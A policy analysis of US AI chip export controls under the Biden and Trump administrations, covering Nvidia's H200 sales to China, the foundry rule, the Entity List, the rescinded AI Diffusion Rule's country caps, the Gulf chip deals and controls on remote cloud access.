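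A full $50 billion a year from China would still matter. Nvidia spends about 7.5% of its revenue on research, so at that rate the extra sales would add $3.75 billion, or about 14%, to its research budget. But a company with this much cash left over is probably already funding most of the research it considers worthwhile. The claim may be stronger for AMD, which is much smaller, or if American demand for chips falls and Nvidia needs other customers.

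Nvidia also earns less on an H200 sold to China than on one sold elsewhere, because it has not been able to pass any of the 25% tariff on to its customers. The $2.4 billion of sales in the quarter ended October 25 made up 2.2% of its data-center revenue, and probably a smaller share of its data-center profit.

### What caused Nvidia's decline?

The timing makes it fairly clear that Washington caused the collapse in sales in the spring of 2025 and that Beijing is the main reason they did not recover in 2026. Nvidia was selling billions of dollars' worth of H20s until the April 2025 license requirement and almost none afterward. That collapse accounts for part of the 44% fall in IDC's figures, because the first half of 2025 included more than three months of unrestricted H20 sales. By May 2026, exporters had American permission for 879,868 chips, but Nvidia told investors that the Chinese government's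 restrictions had kept it from selling all that its licenses allowed.

Beijing's motives are much harder to determine. Supporters of sales can argue that Chinese leaders learned not to rely on Nvidia from three years of American controls, especially the sudden H20 ban, so the H200 offer came too late. Critics can argue that China was always going to replace American chips once its own were good enough, and that the controls delayed this by keeping chipmaking machines out of its factories. Both explanations fit the events of 2026, when the US offered chips, China responded cautiously and Huawei grew rapidly.

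To choose between them, researchers would need to know what China would have done if the United States had never restricted chips, and no other country is similar enough for comparison. They would also need to observe Chinese companies choosing freely between Nvidia and Huawei, which neither government has allowed since April 2025. The 3.4 million requests suggest that many would have chosen American chips. If so, the market-share argument correctly described Chinese companies' preferences but rested on the false assumption that those companies would decide which chips to buy.

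Nvidia has not said whether Beijing, Washington or its own commercial judgment led to the November halt, so the halt does not settle the question. Older chips for China bring in less profit and compete for factory capacity with newer ones that American customers want. If that is why Nvidia stopped, it made a business decision to give up sales that its chief executive had spent months lobbying for permission to make.

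## Which Biden-era restrictions did Trump keep?

The Trump administration kept most of the restrictions on China it inherited in January 2025 and tightened several. Chinese companies still cannot buy Blackwell chips, the best chipmaking machines or high-bandwidth memory. The rules for foundries, which make chips that other companies design, are now stricter for customers in certain countries than they were under Biden. The largest concession was on the H200, an advanced chip whose export to China BIS moved to case-by-case review in January 2026.

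### Blackwell and later chips

Two rules keep the strongest chips from China. Biden's October 2023 thresholds put Blackwell in the most tightly controlled class, and the January 2026 rule kept a presumption of denial for every chip above its limits. The limits are numbers rather than product names, so they also cover Rubin, Nvidia's successor to Blackwell, without any action by BIS. John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, said in November 2026 that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy", according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

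That is accurate as a description of licensing policy, though some Blackwells may have reached Chinese companies through their subsidiaries abroad.

### Chipmaking machines and memory

Chip factories deposit, pattern and etch many layers of material on a silicon wafer. A handful of American, Dutch and Japanese companies make the best machines for these steps. Since October 2022, BIS has required a license to send machines on its control list to China. It has also required a license for almost any other item under US export rules if the exporter knows that it will go to a Chinese plant that makes advanced chips. For logic chips, which do the calculating, "advanced" means roughly the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer.

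In the last days of Biden's term, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) wrote that chips above its thresholds are "extremely challenging" to make without American technology, software and tools. It said that controlling these had therefore significantly reduced China's ability to produce such chips itself. In December 2024, the bureau had added more machines to its control list and issued new foreign direct product rules that cover some machines made outside the United States.

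The Trump administration has left these controls in place but does not appear to have added any important ones in 2026. The action plan had recommended controls on sub-systems inside chipmaking machines, but BIS did not include any in its January, April and November chip rules. In May 2025 the administration told the leading suppliers of chip-design software that they needed licenses to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in early July.

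The Trump administration was stricter than Biden's with the Chinese plants of Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, and Taiwan's TSMC. Biden had made the companies "validated end users", meaning BIS had vetted them in advance and their suppliers did not need a license for each shipment of American equipment. In August 2025 BIS announced that it would end this status on December 31. It planned to grant licenses to keep the existing plants running, but not to expand their capacity or upgrade their technology. All three companies then received annual licenses for 2026, so their Chinese plants could keep operating, but their supply of American equipment now depends on a yearly decision in Washington.

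The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, which covered every type then in production, still apply. Huawei needs this memory for its own AI chips, and the three main suppliers are Samsung and SK Hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States. BIS can restrict sales by Samsung and SK Hynix because both companies use American tools. High-bandwidth memory keeps its own entry on the control list, according to Morrison Foerster, and BIS left it out of the November 2026 controls on remote access.

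BIS also kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips when it formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in November 2026. Morrison Foerster calls this a "major development", and says the same of BIS's decision to keep an exception for some shipments during manufacturing.

### How the foundry rule works

A chip designer usually sends its plans to a foundry such as TSMC, which makes the chips on wafers. A packaging company then cuts the wafers into pieces called dies, joins them to each other or to memory, and tests the result. Before January 2025, foundries relied heavily on what designers told them about the finished product. BIS had warned them in 2023 to be suspicious of any product with high-bandwidth memory and more than 50 billion transistors, the switches that do the computing.

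BIS later concluded that the warning was too easy to get around. Some chips with fewer than 50 billion transistors were powerful enough to need a license. A customer could also order dies just under that number and have another company package them into a more powerful product. Foundries could not always check a chip's performance, because it is hard to judge from the design file and a contract might forbid them to analyze the file. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend 910B, an AI chip, four years after American rules cut Huawei off from TSMC.

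Under BIS's January 2025 rule, a foundry or packager must presume, unless proven otherwise, that any logic chip of the 16/14-nanometer generation or newer belongs to the most tightly controlled class and is meant for data centers. The data center presumption matters because BIS exempts chips with a TPP under 4,800 that are meant for other uses. A designer cannot easily mislead a foundry about a chip's generation, since the foundry knows which manufacturing process it is using.

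There were three ways to overcome the presumption, as described by 이 (2026), in *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, an article in the South Korean newspaper Electronic Times:

- BIS has approved the designer by name, or the designer counts as "authorized".
- The foundry itself verifies that the chip does not exceed the limits.
- A packager on BIS's approved list packages the chip and confirms that the final product has fewer transistors than the limit, normally 30 billion.

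To count as authorized, a designer must have its headquarters in Taiwan or a partner country on BIS's list. Neither the designer nor its ultimate parent can be located in a country under a US arms embargo, and the designer must give the foundry information to pass on to BIS. The list of approved packagers has 24 companies, six of them South Korean.

Transistor count is easier to check than performance but is an imperfect substitute for it. Nvidia's H100 has 80 billion transistors and a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, or about 200 for every billion transistors. At the same ratio, a chip with just under 30 billion transistors would have a TPP of about 5,900, well above the 4,800 threshold. A company that knew the chip's performance would still need a license to send it to China, but a company that knew only the transistor count might not realize that a license was required.

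The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) meant authorized status to be temporary. To keep it after April 13, 2026, a chip designer would have had to apply for approval, and it would have lost the status 180 days after applying unless BIS had approved it by then. BIS (2026) modestly loosened this requirement in a rule that took effect six days before that date, moving the deadline to December 31, 2026. A designer that applies on the last day can keep its status until late June 2027 without approval.

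The decision in May 2025 not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule created a larger problem. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework and the Foundry Due Diligence Rule* explains that the Diffusion Rule and the foundry rule were supposed to work together. The foundry rule required TSMC to presume that an advanced die was an AI chip, and the Diffusion Rule required a license for AI chips almost everywhere. Without that license requirement, it was unclear whether TSMC could send advanced dies to an unapproved designer outside China without the usual checks. Moolenaar urged BIS, in a letter from the House Select Committee on China, to clarify that the foundry rule was still in effect. He wrote that exports of this kind had supplied Huawei with millions of dies.

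### What changed for foundries in November 2026

The November 2026 rule removed most of this doubt, because BIS amended the foundry rule instead of repealing it. It also closed two of the three ways to overcome the presumption for designers in certain countries. According to 이, neither a foundry's own check nor an approved packager's count is now enough if the designer is in China, Russia or another country on three BIS watch lists, or has its ultimate parent there. The same applies to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The only way left is for the designer itself to be approved or authorized.

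Suppose a Malaysian start-up designs a camera chip with 10 billion transistors and has Samsung make it on an advanced process. Before November, Samsung could ship the chip without a license after making the necessary checks. Now either the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) must approve the start-up or Samsung must get a license, even though the chip is far too weak to train AI models. BIS was worried that a Chinese company could set up a similar start-up as a front and order an AI chip in pieces small enough to pass. It said the change would give the government "critical oversight" of companies that use advanced factories in third countries.

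이 expects Samsung's foundry business and South Korean packagers to suffer because smaller designers without approved status were the main users of the closed routes. Chinese companies that design ordinary chips could lose more. If the rule works as 이 describes, a Chinese phone maker can no longer rely on a low transistor count to have an advanced processor made in Taiwan. The AI chip rule would then affect many of the advanced logic chips that Chinese companies order abroad.

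In many other countries, the presumption now matters less than Biden intended, because BIS rescinded the worldwide license requirement at the same time. If AI chips do not need a license for a particular country and customer, a foundry can ship a chip without a license even if it presumes that the chip is an AI chip.

### The Entity List and Huawei's chips

The Trump administration also added restrictions, mostly by putting companies on BIS's Entity List. Exporters need a license to send American goods to anyone on the list, and BIS usually denies one. Biden's BIS had listed 13 Chinese organizations involved in developing AI chips in October 2023, and had also restricted sales of foreign-made products to them. It added another 16 companies in January 2025, 14 in China and two in Singapore, in a measure linked to the foundry rule.

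Trump's BIS kept adding companies to the Entity List. In March 2025 it listed dozens of Chinese companies, including subsidiaries of the server maker Inspur. In September it added 23 more in China, two of them for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC, China's leading foundry. On November 23, 2026, it listed seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, three of them with "Megaspeed" in their names, over concerns about diversion through Southeast Asia, according to 日本時事新聞's *米商務省、Megaspeedなど7社をエンティティリストに 東南アジア経由の先端半導体の転用を警戒* (2026). These seven listings target routes that chips may take to China rather than buyers there.

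BIS targeted Chinese AI chips on May 13, 2025, the day it announced it was rescinding the AI Diffusion Rule. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) lists three guidance documents from that day. One applied General Prohibition 10 to China's advanced chips, which forbids people to buy, sell, transport or use an item if they know that someone broke the export rules in making or supplying it. BIS reasoned that a Chinese chip above its performance thresholds had probably involved American technology or tools without the required license. Anyone who used such a chip, even in a third country, could therefore be breaking American law. BIS gave Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples.

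BIS announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls. Within days it issued a new press release warning only that using them risked a violation. *BIS Reverses Course on AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), by the law firm Cassidy Levy Kent, described that week's policy change as a move from broad licensing to "more tailored, risk-based controls".

The Ascend guidance probably does little to reduce computing power in China, because American officials have few ways to enforce it there. A bank or telecommunications company outside China is more likely to heed it, because it may need American suppliers and has more to lose from a US penalty. The guidance therefore helps American chip companies compete with Huawei in other countries, which was also an aim of Trump's action plan.

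### The restrictions in December 2026

The table gives the status of each measure. The last row is a rule that the Trump administration itself introduced in September 2025, which extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. The rule was suspended from November 10, 2025, initially for one year (Federal Register, 2025), but PRIA's *Chip Export Rules Get Nerdy Licensing Tweak* lists a document that extends the suspension.

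| Measure | Status | Rule or decision behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of Blackwell and later chips to China | Kept | October 2023 thresholds; January 2026 presumption of denial |
| Denial of H200-class chips to China | Loosened | January 2026 move to case-by-case review |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment | Kept | Rules of October 2022, October 2023 and December 2024 |
| Limits on equipment for foreign-owned plants in China | Tightened | Annual licenses in place of validated end-user status from the end of 2025 |
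| Controls on high-bandwidth memory | Kept | December 2024 rule |
| Foreign direct product rule for advanced chips | Kept | Worldwide reach of January 2025, retained in November 2026 |
| Foundry checks on designers in certain countries | Tightened | January 2025 rule, as amended in November 2026 |
| Deadline for authorized designers to seek approval | Loosened | April 2026 extension to December 31, 2026 |
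| Entity List | Tightened | Additions in 2025 and November 2026 |
| Extension of the Entity List to affiliates | Suspended | September 2025 rule, suspended since that November |

### Is it consistent to sell chips but not machines?

One reason to treat chipmaking machines more strictly than chips is that a machine can make chips for a decade or more, while a chip provides a fixed amount of computing power and is out of date within a few years. The engineers who run the machine also learn skills they can use in the next factory. A standard wafer has room for about 60 dies the size of the H200's. If half of them work, a factory that processes 10,000 wafers a month, which is small by TSMC's standards, could make 3.6 million chips a year, assuming it could get enough memory. That is about four times the number BIS had approved for China by May 2026.

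Equipment controls also make the market-share argument more plausible. Lutnick wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology, which is unlikely if Huawei can supply all the good chips they want. The controls limit Huawei's output, which gives Chinese companies a reason to keep buying from Nvidia. If BIS lifted them, Huawei could eventually meet the demand, and the US would lose the sales and any influence that came with them. People who want Nvidia to keep its Chinese customers therefore have good reason to support strict equipment controls.

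The case against the combination is that the controls were meant to leave China short of computing power, and chip sales relieve the shortage. By CNAS's estimates, sales up to the January rule's cap would give Chinese companies twice as much new computing power as their own factories could in 2026. The United States also refuses to sell China high-bandwidth memory for Huawei's Ascend chips, but each H200 contains 141 gigabytes of it. That memory is hard to remove and reuse, so it does not help Huawei build chips, but companies that buy the H200 still benefit from it.

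The foundry rules are even harder to explain as an attempt to deny China computing power. A Chinese company that designed a chip as powerful as the H200 could not have TSMC make it, but Nvidia can apply to sell that company H200s, which TSMC also makes. The company would get the same computing power either way. BIS can limit how many H200s Nvidia sells, which is a security reason for the distinction. The other benefit is commercial, because an American company designs the chip and earns the profit.

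The market-share argument also seems incomplete, because it could apply to chipmaking machines too. Applied Materials and Lam Research, two of the largest American toolmakers, each earned more than a third of their revenue in China in their 2024 financial years, a much larger share than Nvidia did. If Chinese sales pay for American research and keep customers dependent, toolmakers could ask for the same treatment. The best reply is that selling machines would strengthen Huawei, while selling chips may take customers from it. The administration's policy is therefore fairly consistent if the aim is to keep China buying American chips, but not if the aim is to keep computing power out of China.

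Beijing held back most of the approved chips in 2026, so the H200 policy added little to China's supply, and the equipment and memory controls continued to limit it. Chinese chipmakers also got more of the orders they need to pay for new factories and Chinese-made chipmaking equipment.

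## How did the rules for the rest of the world change?

In its last week, the Biden administration issued a plan to require licenses for sales of advanced AI chips to every country. The Trump administration never enforced it. Most countries can buy the chips without a license, while the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have negotiated access company by company. Both administrations wanted the world to use American AI. The Biden plan would have allowed large sales only to buyers that met published security standards. Trump officials set terms deal by deal and have published few of them.

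### Why Biden officials wanted a worldwide rule

In October 2023, BIS extended its license requirement for advanced chips beyond China to other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. Officials worried that Chinese companies were renting chips in foreign data centers or using shell companies to build their own data centers abroad. After the change, officials had to negotiate large sales one at a time.

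The Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI’s Global Spread* (2025) describes how this worked for G42, an Emirati AI company. After months of talks, G42 sold its stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and the United States let it have Nvidia chips in return. Biden officials thought the deal was a success but the method was too slow to repeat around the world.

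BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule (90 FR 4544) on January 15, 2025, to replace much of this bargaining with standard terms that offered access in return for security. The Biden White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) said the world's AI should run "on American rails" and that the United States should not offshore the technology. BIS repeated its earlier warning about weapons of mass destruction in the rule's preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), but expected large benefits from advanced models "in the hands of validated entities operating under secure conditions".

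### Three groups of countries

BIS first required a license for the most tightly controlled chips worldwide, then eased the requirement for some countries. *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the regulatory text archived by AGORA, divides the world into three groups.

The first group was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A company located and headquartered in these countries could buy any number of chips without a license. It only had to sign a certificate promising, among other things, not to pass the chips to companies outside the group without BIS's permission.

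Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China, still faced a presumption of denial, as did their companies' subsidiaries abroad.

The middle group included every other country, among them India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and Yemen. BIS would presume approval for sales to each country until that country reached a cap on its total computing power, and would refuse sales after that.

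### The caps in H100s

The cap for each middle-group country was 790 million TPP for the years 2025 to 2027. BIS also exempted small orders, up to 26.9 million TPP per buyer per year. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so:

790,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 49,900 H100s per country

26,900,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 1,700 H100s per buyer per year

About 50,000 H100s would cost roughly $1.25 billion, according to Harithas's CSIS report *The AI Diffusion Framework* (2025). The cap covered all three years together, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward it. A government that gave the United States assurances about export controls and technology security could double its cap.

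The exemption was meant for buyers such as universities and hospitals, and the White House said the overwhelming majority of chip orders were small enough to qualify. These purchases did not count toward the country's cap, and the allowance renewed every January, so thirty separate companies could together have bought about 50,000 more chips a year. To make the exemption harder to abuse, BIS counted everything owned by one parent company as a single buyer and wanted advance notice of shipments of 3.2 million TPP, or about 200 H100s.

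Weaker chips did not count toward the purchase limits. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) gives the H20 as an example. A middle-group country could therefore have bought any number of H20s, which run trained models well.

A cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed the same total computing power whether it was filled with about 50,000 H100s, 22,000 B200s or 13,200 of the later GB300s. Harithas complained that the caps would shrink as chips improved, because they would allow fewer chips. But the computing power allowed would have shrunk only relative to the biggest American clusters, which keep growing. The fixed limits on China worked the same way, but were much stricter than these caps on friendly countries.

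### Trusted data center operators

The cap mattered less than it seemed, because the largest buyers could apply for a trusted status that took them out of it.

Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could become "universal validated end users" and build data centers in most of the world without a license for each one. They could place no more than 25% of their total AI computing power outside the first group of countries, and no more than 7% in any single country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States. An American company with a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States but could have put 70,000 in Malaysia, more than Malaysia's entire cap.

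These limits would mostly have kept AI data center capacity where it already was, so few companies would have had to bring chips home. Harithas cites industry data showing that the United States already had more than half of the world's capacity, and the first group as a whole had more than three quarters.

Companies from middle-group countries, such as G42, could become "national validated end users". They needed a separate approval for each country they operated in, and each approval came with an allowance that grew over time:

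| Date | Allowance per company and country (TPP) | In H100s |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 633 million | about 40,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 1.58 billion | about 100,000 |
| Fourth quarter of 2026 | 4.27 billion | about 270,000 |
| 2027 | 5.06 billion | about 320,000 |

Chips bought by trusted operators did not count toward a country's cap, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), so in practice the cap limited buyers that had not met the security standards. The UAE could therefore have had several hundred thousand chips if the chips' owners qualified as trusted operators.

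Under the standards, an operator could have no ties to the Chinese military and could not depend on Chinese AI chips or advanced networking equipment. It had to vet its staff and have outside assessors certify its cybersecurity every year. Server rooms could have no windows, and the site needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to report to BIS twice a year on where their chips were. National operators also had to list their customers and show that they could prove the chips had not left the country, for example by timing signals to nearby servers. The operator was responsible for making sure nobody used the chips for censorship or unlawful surveillance.

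### Controls on model weights

A rival that steals a model's weights can use the model without the chips needed to train it. BIS therefore created the first license requirement for weights. It covered models whose developers kept the weights private and used more than 10^26 operations in training. BIS would, by default, deny licenses to send these weights to any recipient headquartered outside the first group.

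Anyone could still publish weights, and BIS would not control a closed model that was no more capable than the best published one. The Carnegie Endowment noted in January 2025 that no existing model was large enough for the control to apply. The rules restricted where companies trained and stored the strongest models, but not who could use them. Trusted operators needed permission to train such models in middle-group countries, though customers there could use them over a network.

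### Objections to the rule

Oracle, which runs data centers in many countries, called the rule "by far history's worst government technology idea". Nvidia also lobbied hard against it. Both companies stood to lose sales, but industry critics also made the strategic argument that caps and paperwork would drive most of the world to Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent.

Biden officials replied that China had few AI chips to export. Huawei did not appear to have built any data centers abroad with its own advanced chips, and Chinese companies were still smuggling and stockpiling Western ones. The Carnegie Endowment thought much of the reasoning behind the rule was sound but warned that US leverage might shrink as Chinese production grew. In the first half of 2026, Huawei still could not fill the gap that Nvidia had left in China, so the officials seem to have been right for at least half of the period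 that the caps covered.

Many middle-group governments were American allies. Only 13 of NATO's 32 members, including the United States, and ten of the European Union's 27 were in the first group. Poland and the Baltic states, among the strongest supporters of American security policy in Europe, were not in it. Harithas suggests that BIS also considered whether a country could enforce export controls and whether chips sent there might be diverted elsewhere.

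Harithas expected the most resentment in countries whose plans depended on AI, such as India, Malaysia and the UAE. He thought they would first try to move up into the favored group, but might eventually build a mid-level alternative to American technology together. The exemption for published weights also gave them a reason to adopt open models, and many of the best open models are Chinese. A common reply was that most of these countries would never want 50,000 chips. Harithas answered that governments react very differently to being forbidden to compete than to being unlikely to win. This is plausible, but the rule ended before anyone could see how they would react.

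The rule also had supporters in both parties and in the industry. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party encouraged the Biden administration to go ahead with it. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep and strengthen the rule, arguing that it was essential for competing with China and reducing smuggling.

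### How the rule ended

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of the rule. On May 13, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. It promised a replacement "in the future", according to Nextgov's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months, though its country caps never applied. Morrison Foerster notes that exporters were unsure whether some parts were still valid, particularly those that repeated older guidance. BIS formally removed most of the rule on November 19, 2026, including the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and the control on model weights.

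Biden's rule would have required a country's companies to meet conditions before they got large numbers of chips, whereas under Trump's rules a country can lose access after a problem such as evasion. None of the main chip rules that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published in 2026 created a new worldwide system of caps or security standards. The November rule requires licenses for five countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, and for data centers anywhere that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new license requirements or a lower status in the export control system.

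### The Gulf agreements

On May 15, 2025, the day companies would have had to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, Trump and the president of the UAE unveiled plans in Abu Dhabi for an AI campus. The campus would use 5 gigawatts of power, with 1 gigawatt in the first phase, and would be the largest such project outside the United States, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). G42 would lead the project with American partners.

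Reuters reported that month that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. A fifth would go to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. If G42's 100,000 chips were all GB300s, they would equal about 380,000 H100s, so in one year G42 could have bought more than Biden's rule would have allowed it to own by the end of 2027.

The first approvals were much smaller. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s, or about 132,000 H100s by Harithas's conversion. This was close to Biden's schedule, which would have allowed a trusted national company that met his security standards about 120,000 H100s in the first quarter of 2026 and 170,000 in the second. The department said it had attached rigorous security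 and reporting requirements but did not publish them, so outsiders cannot tell whether they were as strict as Biden's.

Evidence about deliveries is patchy. Microsoft said in November 2025 that licenses it got under Biden had let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s in the UAE, or about 6,800 H100s by TPP. It had just received a license for the equivalent of 60,400 more A100s. In Saudi Arabia, AMD's MI355X chips were running by the end of August 2026 and serving customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026).

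In October 2026, Humain announced a further expansion of up to 84 megawatts. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that this would involve about 27,000 Nvidia chips, with the first Blackwells due before the end of the year and the newer Rubin systems in 2027. An unnamed American customer would use 50 of the 84 megawatts, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). If the chips are divided in the same proportion, Humain would have only about 11,000 for its other customers, although all 27,000 would be in Saudi Arabia.

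At Humain's planned ratio of about 320 chips per megawatt, 5 gigawatts at the Abu Dhabi campus would be enough for about 1.6 million chips, though newer chips may need more power.

### License-free chips for the UAE

On July 10, 2026, BIS let some buyers in the UAE get advanced chips without a license. The rule, published in the Federal Register, removed the UAE from two groups of countries that BIS monitors because of concerns about missiles and about chemical and biological weapons, and moved it into a group of close partners.

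Most of BIS's reasons were diplomatic. The law firm Baker McKenzie lists the UAE's status as a major defense partner, its role in Operation Epic Fury (the American campaign against Iran), its commercial ties with the US and its commitment to effective export controls. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, also links the decision to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy toward Iran.

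The UAE did not get unrestricted access. Arnold & Porter's *Moving Up the Country Ladder* (2026) explains that BIS kept the general license requirement for chips and exempted only sales in which the recipient and every end user are on an approved list. The list has three kinds of buyers:

- UAE government agencies, including the defense ministry and the armed forces, but not state-owned companies or government contractors.
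- G42 and its subsidiary Core42.
- Certain American companies and their subsidiaries. Freifeld names Amazon, Apple and xAI.

G42 and Core42 must "become U.S. companies" by April 10, 2027, to stay on the list, according to Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *U.S.-UAE Cooperation Deepens, as BIS Eases Export Control Restrictions on UAE* gives April 6 as the date their authorization expires unless BIS acts. Becoming a US company would give US courts and regulators more power over G42. But a company can move its headquarters without changing its owners, and the condition is much less detailed than Biden's standards about how G42 must protect its chips.

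Mattone (2026) reported in *Trump sblocca i chip per gli Emirati, nonostante il rischio cinese* that G42 could buy the most advanced chips without limit, and that critics feared it might rent the computing power to China. The approved list is a weak defense against this, because a customer who rents computing power never receives a chip. The November rule on remote access covers such rentals, at least for large amounts of computing power.

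BIS also promised to "favorably review" applications involving MGX, a state-backed Emirati investment firm. *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Democratic Senator Elizabeth Warren attacked the decision and wanted Lutnick to testify about the risks to national security. MGX had made a $2 billion investment using a digital currency issued by a company linked to the Trump family.

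### The American AI Exports Program

The administration's main offer to other countries is help buying American AI. The action plan had recommended a program to export "full-stack" packages, and Trump's Executive Order 14320 of July 23, 2025, gave the Commerce Department 90 days to create it. The department announced the program on October 21, the deadline, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. Each package consists of hardware and cloud services, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications.

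The department did not ask for proposals until the following spring. Groups of companies could apply between April 1 and June 30, 2026, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026). In the official notice, the department said it aimed to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete proposal. On that timetable, the last decisions would have come around September.

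DLA Piper's *Department of Commerce seeks AI technology packages for export promotion* (2026) describes the program as a new opportunity for companies throughout the AI industry. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, companies it selects may get introductions to foreign governments, faster review of export licenses and referrals for federal financing, but none of these is guaranteed. An American company must lead each group, and the department generally expects at least 51% of the hardware content to be American.

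The program is not a substitute for Biden's AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required foreign companies to show that they could protect the chips, while the program lets American companies apply for help selling them. The security measures in a package are meant to protect the customer's AI systems and do little to stop the customer from reselling chips. Faster licensing helps only where BIS still requires a license, which it doesn't in most of Europe.

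### Does bargaining give more control than a general rule?

The table covers the most tightly controlled chips and compares the AI Diffusion Rule with the rules in force in December 2026. It applies to buyers that have no Chinese parent company and do not rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies.

| Buyer | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A German company | No license after a one-time certificate | No license |
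| A Polish company | A share of a cap of about 49,900 H100s, or more as a trusted operator | No license |
| G42 in the UAE | Up to about 320,000 H100s by 2027 as a trusted operator | No license until April 2027, and then only if it has become American |
| Humain in Saudi Arabia | The same allowance as G42 | License required, on terms set by negotiation |
| A Malaysian company | The same rules as for the Polish company | License required since November 2026 |

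These rules are much looser for most of the world than Biden's plan, but they differ less from the rules he actually enforced. A Polish company did not need a license in 2024 either, and a Saudi one did. The UAE has gained the most, while Malaysia now has a requirement it did not have under the 2023 rules.

Negotiating with a single company can sometimes get more from it than a general rule would. The clearest example is G42's agreement under Biden to remove its Huawei equipment, which worked because the United States withheld the chips until G42 agreed. In July 2026 BIS reversed the order, letting G42 buy chips without a license for nine months before it has to become an American company. If G42 misses the deadline, BIS can require licenses for new chips, but it will be much harder to do anything about those already in Abu Dhabi.

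Bargaining also makes it easier to put other aims ahead of security. Biden's standards were the same for every applicant, so a government's help in a war could not make up for an operator's poor security. BIS cited both military help and trade among its reasons for favoring the UAE. BIS's private terms with G42 and Humain may still be strict, but only the companies and the government know whether they are.

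On the other hand, Biden's rule was never tested in practice. BIS would have had to check reports from data centers in well over a hundred countries on a small budget, with help from governments that resented the rule. The rule also relied on some bargaining, since a country could double its cap only by agreement with the United States, and national operators needed an arrangement between the two governments.

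On balance, a general rule would have given the United States more control over where large numbers of chips went, if BIS had the staff to enforce it. Bargaining works only with buyers that need a license, and buyers in most countries now don't. Gulf buyers did need licenses, which gave the administration the leverage to insist on strong security conditions. It has published one major condition for G42, which the company does not have to meet until April 2027.

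## Can Chinese companies use American chips abroad?

Until November 19, 2026, a Chinese company could rent advanced American AI chips in another company's Malaysian data center without a license, although it needed one to buy the same chips for its own data center there. Biden officials knew about this gap and left office without closing it. The Trump administration now requires a license when a data center abroad gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 758 Nvidia H100s provide. BIS will judge applications case by case, so it can refuse them but has not committed to doing so.

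### Renting computing power

A customer in Beijing can train a model on rented chips by sending data and code to a data center over a network, then downloading the finished model. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, which a fast connection can carry in under an hour. Chips in Malaysia are therefore nearly as useful to the customer as chips in Shanghai, although the data center's owner can cut off access at any time.

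BIS long treated this kind of rental as outside its rules. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the policy to a January 2009 advisory opinion, in which BIS concluded that export regulations did not cover cloud computing capacity. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014. The agency regulates exports of goods, software and technology, and someone who uses a distant computer does not necessarily receive any of them. This mattered much more after October 2022, when Chinese companies could no longer freely buy the best chips but could still rent them.

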